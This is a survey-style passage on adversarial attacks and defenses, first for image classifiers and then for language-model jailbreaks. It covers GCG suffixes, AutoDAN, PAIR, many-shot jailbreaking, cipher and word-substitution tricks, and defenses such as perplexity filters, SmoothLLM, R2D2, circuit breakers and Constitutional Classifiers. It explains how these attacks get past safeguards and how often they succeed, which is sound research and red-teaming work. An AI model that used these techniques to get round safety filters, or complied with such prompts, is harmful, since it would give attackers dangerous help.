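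Cascade adversarial training, another defense of the time, used saved iterative attacks against one model to train a second. With changes limited to about 4 levels, the second model classified 16% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with over 70% for a model trained using the method of Mądry and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the second model also trained on fresh one-step attacks.

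Generating new adversarial examples during training wasn't enough by itself. Goodfellow et al. and Kurakin et al. had both done this, but with one-step attacks. Kurakin et al. had also tried iterative attacks, got no benefit and suspected that they needed much larger models. Mądry et al. found that model size did matter, since their smallest networks gave every picture the same label when trained with PGD. Other researchers later made one-step training work too, by starting the step from a random point. A 2020 model trained this way is nearly as robust as the one from Mądry et al. and takes far less computation to train.

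### The audits of 2018 and 2020

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They included every accepted defense that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, except for two that offered mathematical proofs. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. Like defensive distillation, these defenses made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The audit came out in February, more than two months before the conference.

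Some defenses process the picture before it reaches the classifier, using a step with no usable gradient, such as compression. Athalye and colleagues ran that step normally but computed the gradient as if the step left the picture unchanged. This approximation was accurate enough to guide an attack. One set of such defenses had kept accuracy above 60%, and the attack reduced it to 0%.

Other defenses added randomness. One resized each picture by a random amount and put a random border around it, so an attack prepared for one combination of size and border failed on the next. Its designers had dismissed attacking many combinations at once as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues built such an attack by averaging the gradient over random combinations, and it reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

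The defense that partly survived used a generative model to replace each picture with a similar, generated one. The attack worked 45% of the time. Athalye and colleagues attribute the attack's failures to imperfections in the replacement process, and argue that the principle behind the defense gives no protection.

The two defenses that performed as claimed were cascade adversarial training, whose claims were modest, and the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy. A third paper combined in-loop training with a new way of encoding pixels and reported 80%, but its designers had trained the model against their own attack, which worked poorly on the encoding. A better attack reduced the model's accuracy to 30%, below the 47% for PGD training, so the model would have done better without the new encoding.

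The audit also gave researchers a list of warning signs. One is a one-step attack doing better than an iterative attack, and another is an attacker without full access doing better than one with it. A third is an attacker ever failing when there is no limit on the size of the change. Mądry and colleagues had caught an earlier paper showing this third sign. It reported 70% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With any limit over 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same gray square.

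By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defense knew that they should try adaptive attacks on it. That year Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues tested thirteen defenses from leading conferences and got past all of them, though each had been published with some attempt at an adaptive test. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different strategies, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. But these papers had passed peer review, and two years of published advice had not made their tests reliable. Many of the researchers who built these defenses had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defense, without redesigning it for their own.

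### Limits of the training

PGD training, the defense that survived the audits, protects only against the changes in the set 𝒮. Athalye and colleagues note that a model trained with a limit on the change to each pixel gains little protection against attacks with a different kind of limit, such as one on the total change across the picture. Mądry and colleagues at first reported that their MNIST model resisted those attacks too, but in a later version of the paper they conceded that it was much weaker than it had looked. An attack that used no gradients had succeeded where PGD failed, probably because the model had learned to turn gray pixels black or white, which obfuscates the gradient.

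The same MNIST model's accuracy also dropped sharply when the attacker's changes slightly exceeded the size limit used in training. Many real attacks aren't confined to such limits. Cropping or blurring, as on the phishing pages that NIST describes, can change pixels by far more than 8 levels.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, which fell from 95.2% to 87.3% in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Kurakin and colleagues had lost less than one point, but their training gave no real protection against iterative attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss for 186 defended models. About half could be compared with the published accuracy of an ordinary model of exactly the same design, and the average gap in this group was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, with the usual limit on changes to each pixel. These gaps are approximate because the ordinary figures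 come from many sources with different training recipes. With a loss of 8 points, a service that classified a million pictures a day would make about 80,000 more mistakes daily, even if nobody attacked it.

### From 44% to 74%

Bunzel's models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defenses with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. If somebody finds a stronger attack on a particular model, the leaderboard lowers that model's score. These are its figures for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels:

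| Model | Untouched pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Current leader, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Mądry and colleagues first reported 45.8% for their model, and years of work on better attacks have lowered that by less than two points. No other early defense in this cycle has lasted as well. The current leader still uses adversarial training, but with a much larger network and 300 million synthetic pictures, compared with the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. An attacker can still change its answer on about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise get right. Progress has been smaller on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the RobustBench leader scores 75.22% on untouched pictures and 42.66% on attacked ones.

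Progress also seems to have slowed. Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on the leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same CIFAR-10 leader. This may be partly because researchers have moved on to language models, where Nasr and colleagues found researchers repeating the old mistakes in testing.

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that most of the decade's defenses contributed little measurable progress. That is fair to the defenses that avoided adversarial training, but too harsh on adversarial training. A rise from 44% to 74% under a stable test is a real but narrow gain, because it applies to tiny images and one kind of change.

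Testing has improved more broadly. Anyone can now run a standard program, AutoAttack, and see that four published defenses on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard score between 0% and 1.35% on attacked pictures. AutoAttack can still give a defense too high a score. In 2024 a method called MeanSparse, which adds an extra operation to a model that has already had adversarial training, raised the leading model's AutoAttack score to 75.28%. An attack that used the gradient substitution from the 2018 audit then cut the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same model without MeanSparse. MeanSparse versions of two other models, one of them on CIFAR-100, also scored below the originals.

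A mathematical proof of protection would end the cycle of attacks and defenses for the changes it covers, because no later attack could overturn it. But one model from 2020, which has proven protection for 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, classifies only 44.73% of the full test set correctly when nobody is attacking. Schwinn and colleagues write that most methods of proof either don't scale to large collections of pictures or need a lot of extra computation.

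## Machine-written jailbreak suffixes and the defenses built on them

Language models read text as tokens from a fixed list, so an attacker can't change a token slightly, the way they can brighten a pixel, and has to either replace it or leave it alone. For a long time this made the gradient attacks that defeated image classifiers hard to use on chatbots. As late as June 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported that automatic searches couldn't reliably jailbreak chatbots, and people wrote most working jailbreaks by hand.

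In July 2023 Zou, Wang, Carlini and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that could find jailbreak suffixes automatically. Over the next year researchers built several defenses with GCG in mind, and other researchers got past them. These experiments used models that companies have since replaced, so the success rates from 2023 and 2024 don't describe current models. The experiments still show which defenses held up against more than GCG.

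### How the search works

GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, usually of 20 tokens. The search doesn't aim for a particular harmful answer. It aims for a reply that opens by agreeing and restating the request, because a model that has started this way usually carries on. The loss is:

$$L(x) = -\log p(\text{target opening} \mid x)$$

Here x is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and p is the probability that the model starts its reply with the target opening. The loss is about 6.9 when p is 1 in 1,000 and about 0.7 when p is 1 in 2.

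The search starts with an arbitrary suffix and repeats three steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss at each position in the suffix. This gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement token would lower the loss, and the search keeps the 256 most promising ones for each position.
2. It picks 512 of these replacements at random, each changing a single token, and runs the model on all of them to find the true loss.
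3. It keeps the best one.

The second step is necessary because a gradient is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. A full run of 500 rounds tests 256,000 prompts. An older method, AutoPrompt, was almost the same but tried replacements at only one position per round. With the same number of trials, AutoPrompt made the small open model Vicuna-7B produce an exact harmful string in 25% of cases, compared with 88% for GCG.

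The output looks like gibberish because the loss doesn't reward readable text. Any token that raises the chance of the target opening stays in, whether or not it fits with its neighbors. Some fragments make sense, though. One suffix included an instruction to restate the first sentence beginning with "Sure", which is close to the search's target.

To get a suffix that works for many requests, Zou and colleagues optimized it against the summed loss over 25 requests, sometimes across several models. One suffix worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna-7B, and another on 84% of new requests to Llama 2 7B. They also tried a handful of suffixes made on open models against commercial ones. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Zou and colleagues warned that the GPT figures might be unusually high because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers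 and so resembled it.

They told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the results before publishing, and expected their printed examples to stop working. They also released the code, arguing that the method was simple and that any dedicated team would have found it. Anyone could use the code to make new suffixes, so blocking the printed ones would do little. *AmpleGCG* (2024), by Zeyi Liao and Huan Sun, made blocking even less useful. It points out that GCG keeps only its best suffix and that developers can easily defend against so few, so Liao and Sun trained a model to write many of them.

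### Perplexity filters and fluent attacks

The first defenders took advantage of the gibberish. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

The sum runs over the n tokens of the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 12 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prompts often score in the hundreds, while GCG suffixes can score in the hundreds of thousands.

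Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas proposed filtering prompts by perplexity in August 2023, a month after GCG came out. In September, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the idea on five small models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their filter caught at least 99% of GCG prompts. It also flagged about 6% of normal instructions, or 9% in a version that checked the text in windows of ten tokens. They considered dropping that many harmless requests untenable and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defenses instead.

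Jain and colleagues also attacked their own filter by adding perplexity to GCG's loss, but the search couldn't satisfy both the jailbreak and perplexity goals. At the highest perplexity weight that still left the attack useful, almost every prompt passed the basic filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens raised the windowed pass rate to 32%. They concluded that, unlike detectors for adversarial images, such filters might be hard to evade even for an attacker with full access, but warned that this might only reflect the weakness of existing text optimizers.

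The next month, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published *AutoDAN*, a better search program explicitly designed to get past perplexity filters. It writes the suffix from left to right, as a language model does, instead of repeatedly editing a block of gibberish. It scores each candidate token on how naturally it follows the preceding words and how much it helps the jailbreak. Where grammar allows only one word, AutoDAN usually picks it, so it advances the jailbreak mainly at positions where many words would fit.

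Zhu and colleagues set their perplexity filter to flag 10% of normal prompts. The filter reduced GCG's success on Vicuna-7B from 96.4% to zero, while AutoDAN's stayed at 88%. AutoDAN's suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for normal prompts, so the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of normal prompts to bring AutoDAN's success below 60%. Some of AutoDAN's suffixes contained requests for role-play or for answers in another language, both familiar tricks from handwritten jailbreaks, although nobody had given the program examples of these.

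A different attack from the same month, also called *AutoDAN* (2023), uses a genetic algorithm to produce natural-sounding prompts. HarmBench, a later set of standard tests, uses this *AutoDAN*.

Attackers can also beat a perplexity filter without a better search, by repeating text in the prompt. Perplexity is an average, and a repeated passage is easy to predict, so repetition lowers the score of the whole prompt. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) credits Liao and Sun with this trick, and *GhostPrompt* (2026) used it on models that read both pictures and text. A filter flagged nearly all of GhostPrompt's prompts, but the attack recovered when the researchers repeated the prompt's template four times before the suffix. Checking perplexity over short windows of text should make this harder. But in the "purple" experiment, Kim and colleagues found that a search tuned against the filter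 could bring perplexity well below that of natural text.

These filters still work against the kind of attack they were made for. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that such a filter worked extremely well against a search that produced unreadable text, but poorly against a search that produced readable text. It also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can cause false alarms. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) found that newer, more natural suffixes passed filters tuned to GCG, but that their naturalness gave them no advantage against a filter that checked the meaning of the model's output.

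### SmoothLLM's random typos

Another weakness of GCG suffixes is that they depend on an exact sequence of characters. Robey, Wong and colleagues found in *SmoothLLM* (October 2023) that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce its success rate to below 1%. Their defense, also called SmoothLLM, makes several copies of each prompt, adds random typos to each copy, and runs the model on all of them. It then checks whether most of the answers are harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority.

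Suppose each altered copy has a probability α of stopping the attack. With N copies, the defense succeeds with probability:

$$P = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

This is the chance that at least half of the copies stop the attack. If α is 80%, the chance with ten copies is 99.4%. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that a suffix fails once a certain number of its characters have changed and works otherwise. That is a reasonable approximation for gibberish, but it is less plausible for an ordinary sentence, which people and models can usually understand despite a few typos.

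Without SmoothLLM, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With more than six copies and enough typos, both rates fell below 1%. Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of GCG, which did no better. But SmoothLLM has no usable gradient, so they had to tune this attack on a substitute and hope the suffixes would also work against SmoothLLM. The audits of image defenses had shown that an attack's failure is weak evidence of robustness when the attack fails for lack of a gradient.

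SmoothLLM worked much less well against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording a request in plain language until the target complies. It only halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4. PAIR was designed to find jailbreaks in few attempts, not to defeat SmoothLLM. Several of the same researchers worked on both, and the two came out in the same month, so SmoothLLM had this gap from the start.

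Even when nobody is attacking, the defense requires another run of the model for each copy, and the typos make ordinary questions harder to understand. With 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical knowledge fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. To avoid this loss, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed altering the prompt in ways that keep its meaning.

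### R2D2: training on the attack

Zou and colleagues had suggested adversarial training as the natural next step, but GCG was too slow for this. Jain and colleagues estimated that it takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier, so they trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts instead.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, February 2024) introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2, a more efficient method that ran the attack during training, as Mądry and colleagues had done for pictures. The paper also presented a set of 510 harmful requests, also called HarmBench, for comparing attacks and defenses. This set made it easy to see how far R2D2's protection extended.

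A later comparison in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) includes R2D2 and another version of the same small model, Mistral 7B, with ordinary safety training. The test reused prompts already found by TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores several rewordings at once.

| Attack | Success with ordinary training | Success against R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
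| Plain request | 57.8% | 16.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| TAP | 85.8% | 68.7% |

R2D2 stopped most GCG suffixes and refused more plain requests, but it gave little protection against rewording. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation quality, compared with 7.6 for the ordinary model. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so R2D2 may not account for the whole gap.

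*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, April 2024) describes an attack that got past R2D2 completely. The paper's usual attack put the request into a handwritten template and added a suffix of 25 tokens. A program then changed a few neighboring tokens at random and kept the change if it made an agreeable first word more likely. This search needs the model's probabilities for the next token, but no gradient. The usual attack had worked on many models, but it succeeded only 12% of the time against R2D2.

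The researchers reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse a particular layout, a request followed by a suffix, so they switched to a prompt with an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate. This worked 90% of the time by itself and 100% with the random search. The same prompt did worse on other models such as Llama 2, which supports their view that the weakness was particular to R2D2. The attack was an explicit response to the defense and came two months after it.

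Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted their attack to each model. The standard template never worked on GPT-4o, but a version written for that model worked 72% of the time, and adding the search raised this to 100%. Claude required no search because Anthropic's interface let developers write the beginning of its reply. These figures come from 50 requests, often with several tries at each, and another language model judged the answers.

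Developers could block some of these attacks without retraining their models. Two earlier attacks used a setting in OpenAI's interface to extract the model's probabilities, and they stopped working after OpenAI changed what the setting did. Anthropic didn't reveal Claude's probabilities, which ruled out running a random search on Claude directly, but suffixes made on GPT-4 still worked on some Claude models.

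### Circuit breakers

In a June 2024 paper, Andy Zou and his colleagues cited R2D2's narrow protection and loss of quality as reasons for trying something else. Zou had led the work on GCG and helped create R2D2, and the team also included Maksym Andriushchenko, who had just broken R2D2. They proposed circuit breakers, which act on a model's internal activity while it is writing a harmful answer. They argue that this activity is much the same however an attacker phrases the request.

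Training uses one set of harmful texts and one set of ordinary conversations. For each text, the method compares r, the original model's internal activity, with r′, that of the model in training:

$$L = c_1\,\underbrace{\max\bigl(0,\cos(r, r')\bigr)}_{\text{harmful texts}} \;+\; c_2\,\underbrace{\lVert r - r' \rVert}_{\text{ordinary texts}}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering the first term therefore forces the model's activity away from the pattern that used to produce harmful text. The second term measures distance, and lowering it keeps the model's behavior on ordinary text close to the original. The weights c₁ and c₂ change during training to put more emphasis on ordinary text toward the end. When a trained model starts on a harmful answer, its output tends to break down into gibberish.

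Circuit breakers reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 44.5% to 2.5%. The average success rate over ten tests, including plain requests, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the model's MT-Bench score barely changed. Cygnet, a model that combined circuit breakers with related techniques, gave no harmful answers in nine of the ten tests. The researchers didn't train on published jailbreaks, but they used a saved set of them to choose the method's settings.

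The one test that Cygnet failed used an attack on input embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. An attacker with the model's files can adjust these numbers freely, even to values that no text would produce. In July 2024, one month after the circuit-breaker defense was published, Schwinn (2024) responded to it in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, making a few simple changes to this attack and getting past circuit-breaker models every time. Zou and colleagues had called such an attacker unrealistically strong, and a person typing into a chat window can't adjust embeddings. But in 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke circuit breakers with ordinary text.

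### People with half an hour

Researchers had tested all these defenses mainly against automated, single-message attacks, but real users can hold a conversation. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. For each of 240 HarmBench requests, up to three testers took turns trying to get an answer, with 30 minutes each. Reviewers and a language model then checked the apparent successes.

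Two of the defenses are new here. Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks the model's internal activity during training, and DERTA teaches a model to switch to a refusal even after it has begun to comply. The table gives the share of requests for which each kind of attack succeeded.

| Defense | GCG | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 2.9% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
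| LAT | 2.9% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

In its developers' comparison, Cygnet matched or beat plain circuit breakers in every automated test, though the developers may have used different settings. People found Cygnet easier to jailbreak, so a ranking based on automated attacks would have put the two defenses in the wrong order for human attackers.

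Successful attempts took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and about 92% needed more than one message. The testers often built up to the harmful request with innocent questions. When testing circuit breakers, they noticed that certain words set off the gibberish, so they renamed the forbidden things. One tester complained that the model could break down over a question as harmless as what doctors do, a problem that a general quality score like MT-Bench can easily miss.

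Li and colleagues caution against treating the results as a contest between people and programs. The people had several messages and several attempts, while some of the programs had access to the model's internals. The study was meant to find what single-message tests were missing, not to respond to any one defense. The testers adapted tactics from dozens of earlier commercial projects to each model. The researchers left out defenses, such as R2D2, that were trained against a specific attack.

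They published the successful attempts as a dataset of 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. First, they told the developers of the defenses, removed sensitive material and deleted all the models' answers. They suggested other researchers could use the prompts to test defenses and train automated attackers that hold conversations.

### What still works on current models

GCG suffixes made on one model no longer transfer well to leading commercial models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tuned suffixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and used them for prompt injection. The suffixes succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On other Qwen models, they succeeded roughly a quarter to a third of the time. The rates on the commercial models are far below the 46.9%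 for GPT-4 in 2023, though the tests differ.

Training may explain part of this. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) found that GCG did about as well as a plain request on two newer families of open models, and suggests that developers have trained their models against famous attacks. Only a statement from a developer or the training data itself could confirm this. The paper gives other possible reasons, including a shortcut in its own version of GCG. Published GCG success rates on the same Llama 2 model range from 23.7% to 88%, so a single low figure doesn't prove much. Commercial models may also have less in common with today's small open models than ChatGPT had with Vicuna.

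Researchers are still developing GCG, and not always in response to a defense. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) studies placing the machine-written text before the request instead of after it. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) aims to produce stronger suffixes with less computation. AI agents have also begun to improve the search.

Other methods still get through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that both experts and attack programs can consistently get past the safeguards of leading models, though developers have greatly increased the effort required. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), Opus 4.8 resisted at least 89% of attempts from every family of automated attack tested. Even so, the attacks got 1,315 harmful answers from it and 620 from Fable 5, counting only those that at least four of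 five AI judges agreed were harmful. Successful attacks usually took one or two steps. The study infers that a working jailbreak takes little effort to find, but that leaves out the effort spent on failed attempts.

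## Filters trained on a few observed jailbreaks

R2D2 and circuit breakers were designed to make models that keep resisting jailbreaks without further changes. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that somebody will break any defense, and proposes preparing to repair it quickly. The developer watches for new jailbreaks and, when one appears, trains a filter to block it and similar prompts before many people can use it. Antivirus companies had a similar routine by the mid-1990s, when emulators let them add detection for a new virus in minutes or hours. For jailbreaks, the routine works only if a filter can learn to recognize a whole technique from very few examples.

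### Many-shot jailbreaking

One attack shows why developers might prefer to change a filter rather than the model behind it. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (April 2024) describes a prompt that contains a long made-up conversation, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and ends with the question the attacker wants answered. With only a few exchanges the model still refuses, but with many (Anthropic tried up to 256) it tends to comply. The attack needs a model that can read long prompts. At the start of 2023 models could read about 4,000 tokens, and a year later some could read a million.

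This attack exploits language models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Anthropic found that the attack's success grew with the number of examples according to a power law, as did performance on harmless tasks. Training the model to refuse such prompts only raised the number of examples the attacker needed. Classifying and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

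Anthropic published the attack along with these results after briefing other developers in confidence and adding some protections to its own models. It argued that the attack was simple enough for others to find soon, and that developers still had time to work on defenses because models could not yet cause catastrophic harm.

### RapidResponseBench

Seven months later, Peng and colleagues included many-shot jailbreaking as one of six attack strategies in RapidResponseBench, the test they built for their proposal. For each strategy, they also prepared a variant that would not be used to train the defenses.

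| Strategy | How it works | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model keeps rewording the request | Adds misspellings, translated words and stray characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells the model how to begin its answer |
| Many-shot | Gives many made-up examples of compliance | Gives more examples |
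| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind Llama Guard 2, a filter that reads the user's prompt. The test assumes the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards by reviewing the answer, but not in time to stop it.

One example is too little to train on, so Peng and colleagues used a method they call jailbreak proliferation. They gave a language model a single successful jailbreak and asked it to summarize the strategy, then write a similar prompt for a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts for each strategy. Some of the imitations were useless, including one in which a request for bomb-making instructions had become a request for help with a household warning device.

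They then compared five ways of using the examples and imitations:

- A language model wrote text-matching rules, revising each until it caught the jailbreak without catching known harmless prompts.
- A simple classifier learned to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts using an embedding of each whole prompt.
- The existing filter received the five most similar known jailbreaks along with each new prompt.
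- A language model wrote a reminder about the target model's principles, which the system added to the user's prompt.
- The researchers retrained the filter on the jailbreaks and imitations, mixed with an equal number of harmless prompts.

Retraining the filter on one example of each strategy worked best. It cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new prompts that used the same strategies, and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. The text-matching rules also cut the rate more than 15-fold on the same strategies, but they lost much more of their effectiveness on the variants, as virus signatures did.

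When the researchers retrained the filter only on copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across the two test sets. When they retrained it with all the imitations, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The number of imitations mattered more than the ability of the model that wrote them.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts, though Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. Retraining the filter caused the smallest increase, partly because the researchers adjusted its threshold to keep its refusal rate on the training prompts unchanged. However, the harmless prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The original filter had probably never trained on WildChat, so the retrained one may partly have learned what WildChat prompts look like. It could refuse more harmless prompts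 on a service whose users write differently.

### A hundred tries

Both reductions sound large, but they mean very different things to someone who keeps trying. Suppose that an attack works half the time before the update, and that the update reduces this by a factor of k. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is:

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.5}{k}\right)^{100}$$

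With a 240-fold reduction, each try has about a 0.2% chance of success, and the attacker has about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 15-fold reduction, those chances rise to about 3.3% and 97%. A filter that achieves only the 15-fold reduction would still stop most people who try just a few times.

An attacker's attempts aren't independent. A filter usually treats near-identical prompts alike, so 100 small rewordings may amount to far fewer than 100 independent attempts, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal. The benchmark's unseen variants don't reflect this learning, because the researchers didn't tune them against the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how a developer updates its filter might design attacks with that process in mind.

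### Constitutional Classifiers

Rapid response offers no protection until the developer notices a jailbreak, so the filter should also block some techniques absent from its training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to build such a filter to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

They began with a constitution, a written list of what the filter should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and what it should block, such as advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote questions and answers for every category. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, put them into the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model write new attacks from descriptions of published techniques. Because they document these steps, this is a clear case of defenders reusing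 published attacks, though they used the attacks only to disguise requests whose subject matter came from the constitution.

The result was two filters. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the model's answer as it was being written and could cut the answer off at any word.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to make it answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent between 3,242 and 7,417 hours on the attacks. No jailbreak in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. One seemed to, but it had benefited from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged the answer.

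None of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. In the best reports, testers mostly reworded a question until it looked harmless, or elicited very long answers that happened to match the grader's checklist. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these testers had exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the filter.

But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website, so its strength is little evidence of how well a usable filter would work. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. In an automated test on chemical weapons, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The test included techniques that the researchers had left out of training, but it was static, and the paid testers had not attacked this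 version.

### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and paid the four $55,000 in total. Their successful techniques included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones.

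Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published when the company began using the filters on its products, adds that the four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Even a participant who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth. Participants had some advantages over a criminal, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week.

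The safeguards report also tests rapid response on attacks written by people, which makes for a more convincing test than the benchmark's machine-made attacks. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the earlier paid testing into two halves by date, trained a filter on imitations of the first half, and tested it on the second. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, about 20-fold. This reduction is much closer to the benchmark's result for unseen variants than to its result for the same strategies. It may still be optimistic, because the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old filter.

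Producing the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, but putting it into use could take days. The new filter also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9% before the update.

### The 2026 version and later attacks

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of attack that could get past the first-generation classifiers. One splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model put them together. The other has the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling a chemical a food flavoring, so a filter that checks only the answer doesn't flag it. Participants in the public challenge had used similar disguises, but Cunningham and colleagues credit further testing for their findings and don't say whether the challenge contributed.

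These attacks make the answers an attacker gets less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. When they applied two attacks of this sort to the same questions, its accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They worry that attackers will find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Their first fix was an exchange filter, which reads the answer together with the prompt and so can recognize the code words. It needed more compute, so they added a less compute-intensive filter that screened everything and passed only suspicious conversations to the stronger one. In the final version, the first check is a probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers the model already produces internally as it writes. The probe therefore adds almost no compute. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage,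 which combined the probe's score with a separate filter's.

The table counts high-risk attacks, meaning those that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
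| Two-stage filter | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost reduction is large and easy to verify. The gain in protection is less certain because so few attacks succeeded. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but the chance of seeing one or none would still be about 12%. The systems also protected different models, and testers faced different questions and rewards in some rounds.

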